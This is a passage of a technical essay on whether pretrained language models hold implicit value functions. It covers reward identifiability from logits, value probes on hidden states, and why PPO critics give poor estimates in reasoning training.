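The derivation doesn't depend on the model having learned from human text. A network with random weights also has logits, so it is also the optimal policy for some reward, as is a model trained to produce only insults. If every possible policy is optimal for some reward, then being optimal in this sense isn't evidence that a model has learned what works.

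The problem goes deeper, because a policy doesn't even determine its own value function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that one can take any policy that gives every action some probability, choose any value function at all, and find exactly one reward that fits both. Their theorem covers discounted tasks, but the version for a text that ends is easy to check. Pick any function $v$ that is zero once the text has ended, and define the reward as

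$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - v(s')$$

By the Bellman equation, the Q-value is $r(s,a) + v(s')$, which equals $\tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Since $v(s)$ is the same for every action in the state, it doesn't affect the probabilities, so the optimal policy is again $\pi$.

Consider the solver from the introduction, whose chance of success rose from 0.5 to 0.8 when it found a useful substitution. Suppose it had given that step a probability of only 0.05, and treat the step as one action with a temperature of 1. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here are four value functions that all fit the solver's behaviour equally well:

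| Value function | Before the step | After the step | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Log-probability of the answer so far | 0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.8 | −3.3 |
| Number of commas so far | 3 | 4 | −4.0 |

We get the second row if all the reward comes at the end, as it does in graded practice. The value of a half-finished answer is then the log-probability of what the model has written so far. This value fell by 3 when the solver had its best idea, because the idea was unusual. The third row contains the true chance of success only because we put it there.

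Cao and colleagues explain the ambiguity by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. A policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state, and these make up a value function. We can infer from the policy how each action compares with the alternatives, but not how good it is to be in a given state.

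Changing a reward in this way is called potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) find the same ambiguity in more general settings. Cao and colleagues show that watching an agent pursue the same reward under two different discount rates, or in environments that work differently enough, can resolve the ambiguity. That doesn't help much with a language model, because its environment only ever adds the chosen token to the end of the text.

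### Can the logits settle the matter?

Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not determine the true reward. They therefore limit their guarantee to comparisons between answers to the same prompt, where the undetermined part cancels out. To get a reward for each token, they take $V$ from the logits. But adding 5 to every logit at some position raises $V$ there by $5\tau$ without changing any probability or the training loss, so next-token prediction doesn't determine the level of $V$. Rafailov and colleagues had already pointed out this free parameter.

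Adding a rule that selects one reward removes the ambiguity. *LC-ERD* (2026) describes its endogenous reward as unique, but it gets a unique reward by choosing the smallest one that fits the data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule. These are sensible ways to get a single answer, but they provide no evidence about what the people who wrote the text were trying to achieve.

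A better option is to change the training. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that one form of inverse reinforcement learning is the same as next-token prediction plus a temporal-difference term. The extra term links the values at neighbouring positions, which ordinary pretraining doesn't do.

A fine-tuning experiment suggests that the level of the logits isn't much use as a value function. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 example answers and saved a copy of each model halfway through. It then trained the models further, rewarding each token according to how much more probability the final fine-tuned version assigned it than the halfway copy did. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the resulting answers to those of the fine-tuned models in 57% to 67% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

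Adding the values from the logits made the results worse for all four models. Mistral-7B's AlpacaEval win rate, for example, fell from 61.0% to 53.9%. In theory the added terms shouldn't change which policy is best, so Li, Vu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the values. They also tried using each token's log-probability as the reward, without the halfway copy. The trained models then did worse than the models they started from in 11 out of 12 comparisons. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total and the training favours short answers.

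Still, the successful version gives the defenders some support. Rewarding each token worked better than giving the same total reward at the end of the answer, so the model's probabilities did contain useful information about individual tokens. That information came from the difference between the model's probabilities at two stages of training. The difference measures what the model had learned from good examples, but it doesn't estimate how an unfinished answer will turn out.

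### Two ways to read a score from one model

If a language model contains information about the quality of an answer, its token probabilities may be a poor measure of it. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language models, with the same preference data and the same loss. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. An explicit one adds a small layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the answer.

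In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer replies that agreed. Both kinds scored 100% on the original replies, even with new statements. When the researchers reworded the replies without changing their meaning, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, far worse than guessing.

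Razin and colleagues traced this to the fact that training makes the exact words of a preferred reply more probable, which takes probability away from other words that could appear in the same place. A paraphrase that agrees with the preferred reply competes with it most closely, so it can lose more probability than a reply that disagrees.

They also tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on realistic data. The table shows how often each kind of reward model chose the better answer.

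| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, though, the implicit models did better on maths and code by ten percentage points. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The fall from 97.2% to 51.5% on a different set of maths problems is more worrying for anyone who wants to use these scores in training, where the policy's wording keeps changing.

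Another of their experiments supports the defenders' view. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. An implicit reward model learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new problems, yet it couldn't produce a single correct route. A model's probabilities can therefore separate correct answers from incorrect ones even when the model would almost never write a correct answer itself.

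All of these models had been trained on preferences, so the study doesn't directly test what pretraining provides. But it shows that the same network can hold information about quality in a more robust form than its token probabilities. One practical response is to train a separate network to judge the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one such method, Q-RM, which uses preference data to train a network that outputs a Q-value for each token.

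### What competent writers leave in the text

The defenders' best reply is that much human text records people who were trying to do something and were fairly good at it. Published chess games contain more good moves than bad ones, and most of the code in a well-kept library works. The statistics of such text therefore contain information about what succeeds, although Sutton is right that nothing in next-token prediction checks that information.

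That information could be a soft Q-function. Suppose that chess players choose between a move that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 50% of the time, and that they pick the better move four times out of five. If their choices follow the formula, the gap of 0.10 equals $\tau \log 4$, so the temperature $\tau$ is about 0.07. If the same players prefer some other move to its alternative by two to one, we can estimate that it raises their chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. We can make this second estimate just by counting moves, without seeing how any of those later games ended.

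A model trained on next-token prediction can still capture long-term plans like these. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that any probability distribution over complete texts corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities. It derives the soft Bellman equation from the ordinary rules of probability. A token's probability is the combined probability of all the complete texts that could follow from it. If good mathematicians often open a proof with an odd-looking step that becomes useful three pages later, a perfect predictor will assign that step a high probability. Real models are imperfect predictors, and the result applies equally well to texts that accomplish nothing.

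The chess estimate depends on the players wanting the same thing, taking the same care and knowing roughly what works. The people who wrote the popular error also wanted to be right, but the formula treats their mistake as a preference. Internet text also mixes the aims of teachers, advertisers and people telling jokes. A prompt can narrow this mix of aims, which may be why Li, Xu and colleagues got such different judgements from different instructions.

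Writers also leave a lot out. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) points out that a text may state a mathematics problem and its answer but omit the steps between them. Such a text is a poor record of expert behaviour, even if an expert wrote it. People seldom publish their failed attempts, so text is likely to be an especially poor record of these, and a value function needs to recognise them.

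But some text does record failures and how other people judged them. Suppose that in our collection a correction follows the popular error 80% of the time and the correct answer only 10% of the time. A model that has learned this will still write the error nine times out of ten. But if we show it each answer and have it predict the next reply, it will give a correction a much higher probability after the error. That prediction is an estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model learned it entirely by predicting text.

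This seems a much more promising source of an implicit value function than the logits of the answer. It would also explain how a model could estimate its chances well and still choose badly. We can't determine from the algebra whether pretrained models make such estimates partway through their own attempts, before any verdict appears, but researchers can look for them in the models' activations.

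## Do a model's activations track its chance of success?

A model that has learned from text how people respond to mistakes may also have learned to recognise its own. If so, its hidden states, the activations that each layer produces for each token, should contain some trace of that judgement. Researchers have used value probes to find such a trace in many models, but it is less clear whether the trace works as a value function.

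### Training and scoring a probe

To train a value probe, researchers give a language model problems with checkable answers, save its hidden states and grade its answers. They then train the probe to estimate, from a single hidden state, the probability that the attempt will succeed. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The simplest way to train a probe is to label every saved point in an attempt with the attempt's final mark. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) prove in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that, with unlimited data, the best probe trained this way outputs the average value of all the situations that produce the same activations. This average equals the true value function if the activations preserve everything in the text that affects the chance of success. Other researchers train the probe by TD learning, or sample several continuations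 from each point and train the probe to predict the fraction that succeed.

The usual score for a probe is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. For example, if three successes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.5 and 0.2, the probe puts five of the six success-failure pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 0.83.

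Halving all those scores would leave the AUC unchanged. But the size of a value function's outputs matters too, because TD errors are differences between values. Researchers therefore also check calibration, that is, whether attempts scored at 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time. The Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, reflects both ordering and calibration, and lower is better. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.121 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Such figures are hard to interpret without the model's success rate. If a model is right 86% of the time, a probe that outputs 0.86 regardless of the activations gets a Brier score of 0.12.

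### Predicting what a model knows

In an early and influential Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters, before any reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they showed a model one of its own answers and asked whether the answer was true. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the answers that the model rated as probably true were right much more often than its answers overall. Without the examples, its ratings stayed close to 50%.

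In another experiment, the model had to predict, before answering a question, whether it would get it right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output, called a value head, to predict the share that were correct. They trained the rest of the model along with it, so the experiment shows what a pretrained model can quickly learn to predict, rather than what its activations already contained.

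The value head reached an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. With no further training it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Relevant information in the prompt also raised its estimates. For example, the model's estimated chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

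In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later studied models that reason at length, using attempts in which a model reaches an answer, doubts it and tries again. They divided each attempt at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another language model mark the answer in each part, and trained probes to predict the mark from the hidden state at the end of the part. The probes' AUC was above 0.7 on every dataset, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems worked almost as well on another of similar difficulty, but the AUC fell to around 0.6 when a probe trained on mathematics was tested on logic puzzles.

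Zhang and colleagues could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had stated it. In one model, the probe's accuracy rose steeply over the first tenth of each part, barely changed through the middle, and rose again just before the answer, reaching 79%. Some of the signal is therefore a forecast, but the probe predicts best when the model is about to state its answer.

### A few units that predict success

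In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) investigated where in the hidden state this information sits. They measured the model's chance of getting the right answer, and used the formula linking a policy to its soft Q-values only as motivation. They trained a two-layer probe by TD learning and tested it on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

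They then removed units (single entries in the hidden state) from the probe's input, starting with those that had the least weight. Fewer than 1% of the units were enough to predict success about as well as the whole hidden state. Xu and colleagues call these units value neurons. They found them in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and in tasks that included mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions.

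The probe's predictions were only modestly accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was and 0.62 for using the length of the question. For the smallest model, question length was a better predictor than the probe on both benchmarks. The 0.67 is also slightly inflated, because it uses whichever amount of pruning worked best. When Xu and colleagues instead read the hidden state at the end of the finished answer, the AUC mostly stayed above 0.8.

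In one experiment, they set the top 1% of value units in a single layer to zero while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model normally solves 75.2% of them. The table compares its accuracy after this change with its accuracy after setting to zero either random units or units chosen by Wanda, a standard method for finding the parts of a network that matter most.

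| Layer | Value units zeroed | Random units zeroed | Wanda's units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Zeroing the value units in layer 2 also cut accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on the science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Factual recall hardly changed, with accuracy rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the units may be specifically related to reward.

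The experiment shows that the units matter, but not that they matter because they carry a value estimate. A model that had lost only this estimate might give up too early or persist with bad ideas, but it should still solve some easy problems, just as AlphaGo Zero's network played good Go without lookahead. At 1.2% accuracy, the model seems more likely to have lost the ability to do mathematics altogether.

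The factual tests may also have been easier for the damaged model because their answers are shorter. If the damage ruined one token in 500, a five-token answer would have no ruined tokens 99% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 45% of the time. Xu and colleagues ran the factual tests with layer 2 zeroed, where the harm to mathematics was smallest, so the results don't show whether the damage in layer 5 would have impaired recall.

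Xu and colleagues call their results preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different attempts might select different units, and the selected units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Zeroing a unit whose value is normally very large puts the network in a state it has never been in, whatever the unit represents. They also zeroed four other kinds of unusual units or weights in layer 2, including some known for large activations, and none of these reduced MATH500 accuracy below 65.8%. They still leave the question open, and thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results. A test that set each unit to its average value instead of zero would disrupt the network less.

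### Units that follow surprises

Xu and colleagues also looked for TD errors. They stopped the model after each paragraph of a solution, sampled continuations to estimate the chance of success, and trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph had changed that chance. A small share of the units was again enough for the prediction, and they call these units dopamine neurons, after the ones in the brain. One unit in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

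That unit is a hand-picked example, and the general relationship is weaker. When Xu and colleagues trained and tested only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, the correlation in the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.28 across all layers. It fell to 0.15 when they included changes as small as 0.1. So the activations mostly track large changes, and only weakly on average, though some layers do better.

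It can still be useful. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidates for each next paragraph and continue from the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model which candidate was probably correct.

An older experiment found something similar in a model learning a game from its prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a simple game 30 times in a row. They describe the model as trained only to predict the next token. In each round, the model chose left or right twice, and only the second choice earned a reward. The prompt recorded every choice and result. To play well, the model had to work out that a first choice that earned nothing could lead to a good second one.

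The model often learned the best strategy, while a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. A standard TD learning algorithm described the larger model's choices better than an algorithm based only on immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. One feature's activation had a correlation of 0.58 with the algorithm's TD errors. The activation jumped when the researchers changed the rules partway through and the model got an unexpected reward. Switching the feature off made the model play worse and less like a TD learner.

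This signal looks much like the surprise that Sutton says language models lack. It affects what the model does next but never changes the weights. The prompt also states every reward explicitly, whereas a model halfway through a proof receives no rewards.

The signal may not be specific to reward. Demircan and colleagues also gave Llama a sequence of places visited on a random walk through a network, with no rewards. They again found features that behaved like TD errors, but for predictions of which places would come up later. Training on text prediction may have given the model a general way of learning from prediction errors, which it applies to rewards when the prompt contains them.

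### Is the probe doing the work?

A powerful enough probe could learn to predict whether a mathematical attempt will succeed, even if the model itself doesn't compute this. A large network can be trained to predict success from the raw text of an attempt, but that wouldn't show that the text has a value function. A probe's accuracy is evidence about the model only if the model has already done most of the computation needed to predict success.

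The usual precaution is to keep the probe simple. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if a probe with little capacity can predict something accurately, the information is probably present in an easily accessible form. For the same reason, *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used only linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations. These could estimate how far through an attempt a model was, though less well in long attempts. Zhang and colleagues allowed a middle layer in their probes, but many worked best without one. Xu and colleagues' value probe is less reassuring because it has a middle layer of 1,024 units.

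As another check, Subhnil and colleagues built a classifier that used no activations, only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks and how long its sentences are. On difficult mathematics problems, it predicted the final mark with an AUC of 0.77 or 0.78, depending on the model, while their probe reached 0.81. The probe's advantage is real but smaller than the 0.05 they had decided in advance to require. Much of the information this probe uses is therefore also available from the style of the writing.

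The model may still make an estimate of its own. The text so far is the whole state, so a good enough predictor using only the text could always match the probe. But a high AUC for the probe means little until we know how well a simple text-based predictor would do.

### A hard problem or a bad attempt?

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy or hard, and uses nothing from the attempt itself, would predict success with an AUC of 0.90. But it couldn't identify which steps in an attempt were to blame for a failure, because its estimate would stay the same until the attempt was marked.

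Kadavath and colleagues noticed part of this problem in 2022. Their value head might have learned how hard a question is for any model, rather than whether this model could answer it. They compared two models, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A gave itself an average chance of 46% on the questions that only A could answer and 41% on those that only B could. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. So the predictions contain only a little information specific to each model.

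Xu and colleagues' main tests can't show whether activations track how a particular attempt is going, because they read the activations before the attempt begins. Even a probe that perfectly predicted which questions a model can answer wouldn't show this. Xu and colleagues argue that TD learning stops the probe from relying on fixed features of the question, but before the attempt begins, the probe has only the question to go on.

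Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran a more direct test on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through its layers four times. The model attempted logic puzzles, and the probe read only the first 48 tokens of each attempt. Kirin excluded attempts that had already stated an answer by then. This precaution matters because in an earlier version of the test, 56% of attempts had stated the correct conclusion before the probe stopped reading, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting success.

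The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. But on another 1,164 puzzles, those probabilities did about as well as the probe when combined with simple facts about the question. Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the 73 pairs. This is good evidence that its score reflects something about the attempt itself, though with so few pairs the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on another version of the model.

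A value function should also show where an attempt went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled continuations from many points in each failed attempt and sorted the failures into three kinds. In some, the model had almost no chance from the start. In others, it still had a chance at every point they checked but failed anyway. The rest were recoverable until a particular step, after which almost no continuation succeeded. The dropped minus sign in the introduction would be such a step if the solver never caught it.

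They trained one probe to find that fatal step in the 4-billion-parameter model and ran it ten times with different settings. It never beat a rule that picks a point fairly late in the attempt, based only on the attempt's length. In the larger model, a probe trained on the success rates of continuations did worse than the rule every time. Its estimates at individual steps were further from the measured success rates than a constant guess of zero.

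Their ordinary probe, trained on final marks, performed poorly even at the end of these attempts. In the larger model, it gave a better-than-even chance of being correct to 81% of the attempts with a fatal step and to 47% of those that had stayed recoverable. A probe trained differently on the same activations ranked the recoverable attempts higher.

Subhnil and colleagues don't conclude that the information is absent. They estimated each chance of success from at most 16 continuations, so they may have mislabelled some steps as fatal. They also read some hidden states from slightly too early in the text. When they averaged several probes, the result beat the length rule under one of two training settings. Sampling continuations is still a far more reliable way to find the fatal step. A search that tested about seven points per attempt came within two steps of the labelled step 80% of the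 time, though it used the same samples that had defined the label.

The evidence that activations track a problem's difficulty is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they contain a running estimate of success that could be used to assign credit to individual steps. Trained critics can also learn to distinguish hard problems from easy ones before they can distinguish good attempts at a problem from bad ones.

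### Does the model use the information?

Like Elliot, a model might have an accurate estimate and not act on it. Zhang and colleagues think that reasoning models "fail to exploit" theirs. The model they tested kept rechecking answers after the probe could already predict from its activations that they were right. When they stopped the model as soon as the probe gave its current answer a high chance of being correct, it used 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

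That shows waste, but not necessarily that the model fails to use the estimate. Training that rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize length gives a model no incentive to stop early, because one more check occasionally catches a mistake.

Kirin tried to make a model act on the signal, but pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associates with success didn't improve the answers. Neither did giving the model extra computation on questions that the probe marked as hard. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, since moving the needle doesn't fill the tank. Xu and colleagues' search did improve answers, but it used an outside program to read the probe and make the choices.

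The best evidence that models use such an estimate comes from changing it and watching what they do. Demircan and colleagues did this for rewards in a game. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a broader experiment, in which researchers trained several models to navigate a maze of emotionally neutral symbols, rewarding some moves and punishing others. They then extracted the activation pattern associated with punishment and added it to the models' activations during unrelated tasks. The models became more uncertain, refused more requests and backtracked excessively. The pattern for reward had the opposite effects.

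This is close to the experiment that Elliot's case calls for. A model that backtracks when researchers make things seem to be going badly is responding to something like a fall in value. But the punishment pattern also resembles the patterns for negative emotions and makes words about failure more likely, so it may act as a general mood rather than an estimate of the chance of success. And even if a strong artificial signal affects the model's decisions, the smaller changes in an ordinary attempt may not.

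### Before and after reinforcement learning

Many of the models in these studies had already been trained with rewards, including Kirin's and the Qwen models in Xu and colleagues' zeroing experiments. A probe that works on them therefore can't show that text prediction alone produced the signal it detects. The comparisons with earlier stages of training suggest that part of this signal comes from pretraining and that later training makes it easier to detect.

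Xu and colleagues compared a pretrained Qwen model with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning. When they selected the top 1% of value units in each, the pretrained model shared roughly 45% of its units with each of the other two, where chance would give 1%. This suggests that reinforcement learning didn't create these units from scratch. It is weaker evidence that the units already carried a value estimate before reinforcement learning, because the models could also share units that merely have unusually large activations. The comparison covers which units the probes selected, not how well they predicted success in each model.

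The maze experiments provide similar evidence. Adding the patterns changed the models' behaviour even before any maze training, and the effects largely persisted when the experimenters replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. The experimenters conclude that the base model already represents how well things are going and that reward training uses this representation.

Zhang and colleagues' probe worked much better on a Llama model trained to reason at length than on the ordinary instruction-following version. The reasoning model had learned by imitating R1's outputs, without being trained on rewards itself, so imitating text full of checks and corrections may be enough to strengthen the signal. But the ordinary model wrote much shorter solutions, which gave the probe less data. A fairer comparison would run Kirin's test, which uses right and wrong answers to the same question, on a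 pretrained model and on later versions of it after imitation training and after reward training.

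## Why critics trained alongside language models give poor estimates

A critic must estimate how well a language model will do while training keeps changing that model, and the training relies on the critic's estimates. This is harder than estimating value with a probe, which uses a model whose weights stay fixed. Many developers of open reasoning models have stopped using critics. Since 2024, several groups have compared critics' estimates with measured values to find out what goes wrong.

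### How PPO uses a critic

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Their robot policies were networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units, so adding a critic, a second network that estimates values, took very little compute. Developers usually make a language model's critic by copying the model itself, or a reward model, and replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number.

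In each round of training, the critic estimates the value at every token in a batch of graded attempts. The training program computes an advantage for each token and then adjusts both networks. The policy update uses the same clipping as GRPO, but each token has its own advantage. The critic's update is ordinary regression, which reduces the average squared gap between its predictions $v_t$ and a target $\hat{G}_t$:

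$$L_V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - \hat{G}_t)^2$$

In the simplest version the target is the return that actually followed. For a graded answer, that means the final mark at every token.

The advantages come from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. Without discounting, the formula is

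$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where each $\delta$ is a TD error and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is just its own TD error. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final mark minus $v_t$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. For the solver in the introduction, whose TD errors were +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2, the advantages are:

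| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful substitution | +0.3 | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| Dropped minus sign | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.79 | −0.8 |
| Wrong final answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise from what happens later in the attempt but relies more on the critic being right. The 2015 GAE study treats the critic's errors as the greater danger, because more samples average out noise, whereas a biased estimate can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited data. At $\lambda = 1$, an inaccurate critic causes no bias. The robots usually learned best with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, and most open-source versions of PPO now use 0.95 by default.

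That default has a very different effect on text than on the simulated robots. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a TD error 20 steps ahead counts for about 36% of its full size, and one 100 steps ahead for 0.6%. For the robots, 20 steps lasted a fifth of a second, and a walking robot was rewarded at every step for moving forward. For a language model, 20 tokens are about a sentence, and the only reward may be thousands of tokens away.

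### Why developers adopted critics and then dropped them

When developers began training language models on human preferences, they adopted PPO, including its critic, from robotics and games. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that PPO usually needs fewer answers per prompt than GRPO because the critic estimates the expected reward for each answer separately. Developers also already had a reward model, which seemed a convenient starting point for a critic.

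The disadvantage is the extra memory and computation that DeepSeek wanted to avoid. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that for a model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and the extra numbers needed to train it take up 112 gigabytes. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, dropping the critic saves close to half of a run's memory and leaves one fewer network that can fail. GRPO is the most common choice in a table of open attempts to reproduce R1 in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

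PPO also takes more tuning. In DeepSeek's comparison, it came close to GRPO only when $\lambda$ was set to 1 instead of the default 0.95, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives this extra tuning as another reason to prefer GRPO. Developers might still have accepted these drawbacks if critics had been good at identifying which steps deserved credit.

### Checking a critic against restarts

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the critics' estimates were accurate. They trained models with PPO on mathematics problems, then had each model continue 256 times from the end of each step in an attempt and counted how often it reached the right answer. This success rate estimates the true value with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

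On competition problems, the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model was rarely within 0.05 of this figure early in training, and at its best it was that close about 65% of the time. An estimate from just nine restarts was that close 70% to 90% of the time.

The model must have been almost certain to succeed or to fail at most of the points tested, because nine restarts could not otherwise have scored so well. When the true value is 0.5, for example, they can't come within 0.05 of it, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. The critic often got even the easy cases wrong, rating nearly hopeless positions as good and promising ones as bad.

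In another test, the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, it did little better than choosing at random.

Yet explained variance, the usual check on a critic, had shown nothing wrong. It measures the share of the variation in values that the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. Like a probe, a critic can score well just by recognising hard problems. Suppose half the problems have an average value of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, and that during each attempt the value spends half its time 0.15 above its problem's average and half 0.15 below. A critic that always outputs 0.8 on easy problems and 0.2 on hard ones has an explained variance of 0.8, but it gives no information about which steps helped.

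The critic's errors also grew as an attempt went on, while the errors in estimates from restarts shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble ones from training, but that later steps are too varied for this. Their explanation fits what happened when they raised the sampling temperature to 1 to make the 7-billion-parameter model's attempts more varied. PPO became unstable and diverged, while training with restarts went faster.

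VinePPO replaced the critic with nine restarts per step and kept PPO's other settings. It reached higher accuracy than PPO with both models and on both sets of problems. An update to the larger model took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy on the competition problems in about two-thirds of the time with that model, and in about a third of the time with the 1.1-billion-parameter model. The two methods differed only in where the values came from, so the critic's errors lowered PPO's accuracy. However, the answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, and restarts take more computation as answers get longer.

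### Collapse on long answers

PPO can fail much more severely when answers are long. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) With the usual settings, the model's answers quickly became much shorter and its performance fell, and it ended up solving only 5.6% of AIME problems.

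Yuan and colleagues trace these poor estimates first to building the critic from a reward model. Developers train a reward model to score finished answers, and it tends to score unfinished ones low because they are incomplete. A critic with the same bias will raise its estimate as an answer gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the TD errors add up to 0.4 of undeserved credit. Early tokens had the most inflated advantages because more of this rise was still ahead of them. Yuan and colleagues argue that training therefore favoured early tokens and the model learned to stop sooner.

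*DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO might also shorten answers because its penalty for drifting from the reference copy accumulates over every token. That can't explain this collapse, because Yuan and colleagues set the penalty to zero.

To fix the critic's poor starting point, they trained it before the policy. They kept the policy fixed, had it write answers, and trained the critic on the final marks. After 100 steps of this pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed, which is good evidence that the poor starting point had caused the collapse.

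The second problem Yuan and colleagues identify is the decay of the reward signal. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's targets depend partly on its own later estimates, and the final reward has a weight of only $\lambda^k$ in the target for a token $k$ places earlier. With $\lambda = 0.95$, that weight is 0.006 after 100 tokens and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ after 1,000. Bootstrapping can still pass the signal back a few dozen tokens at a time over many rounds of training, but only if the estimates in between are accurate enough.

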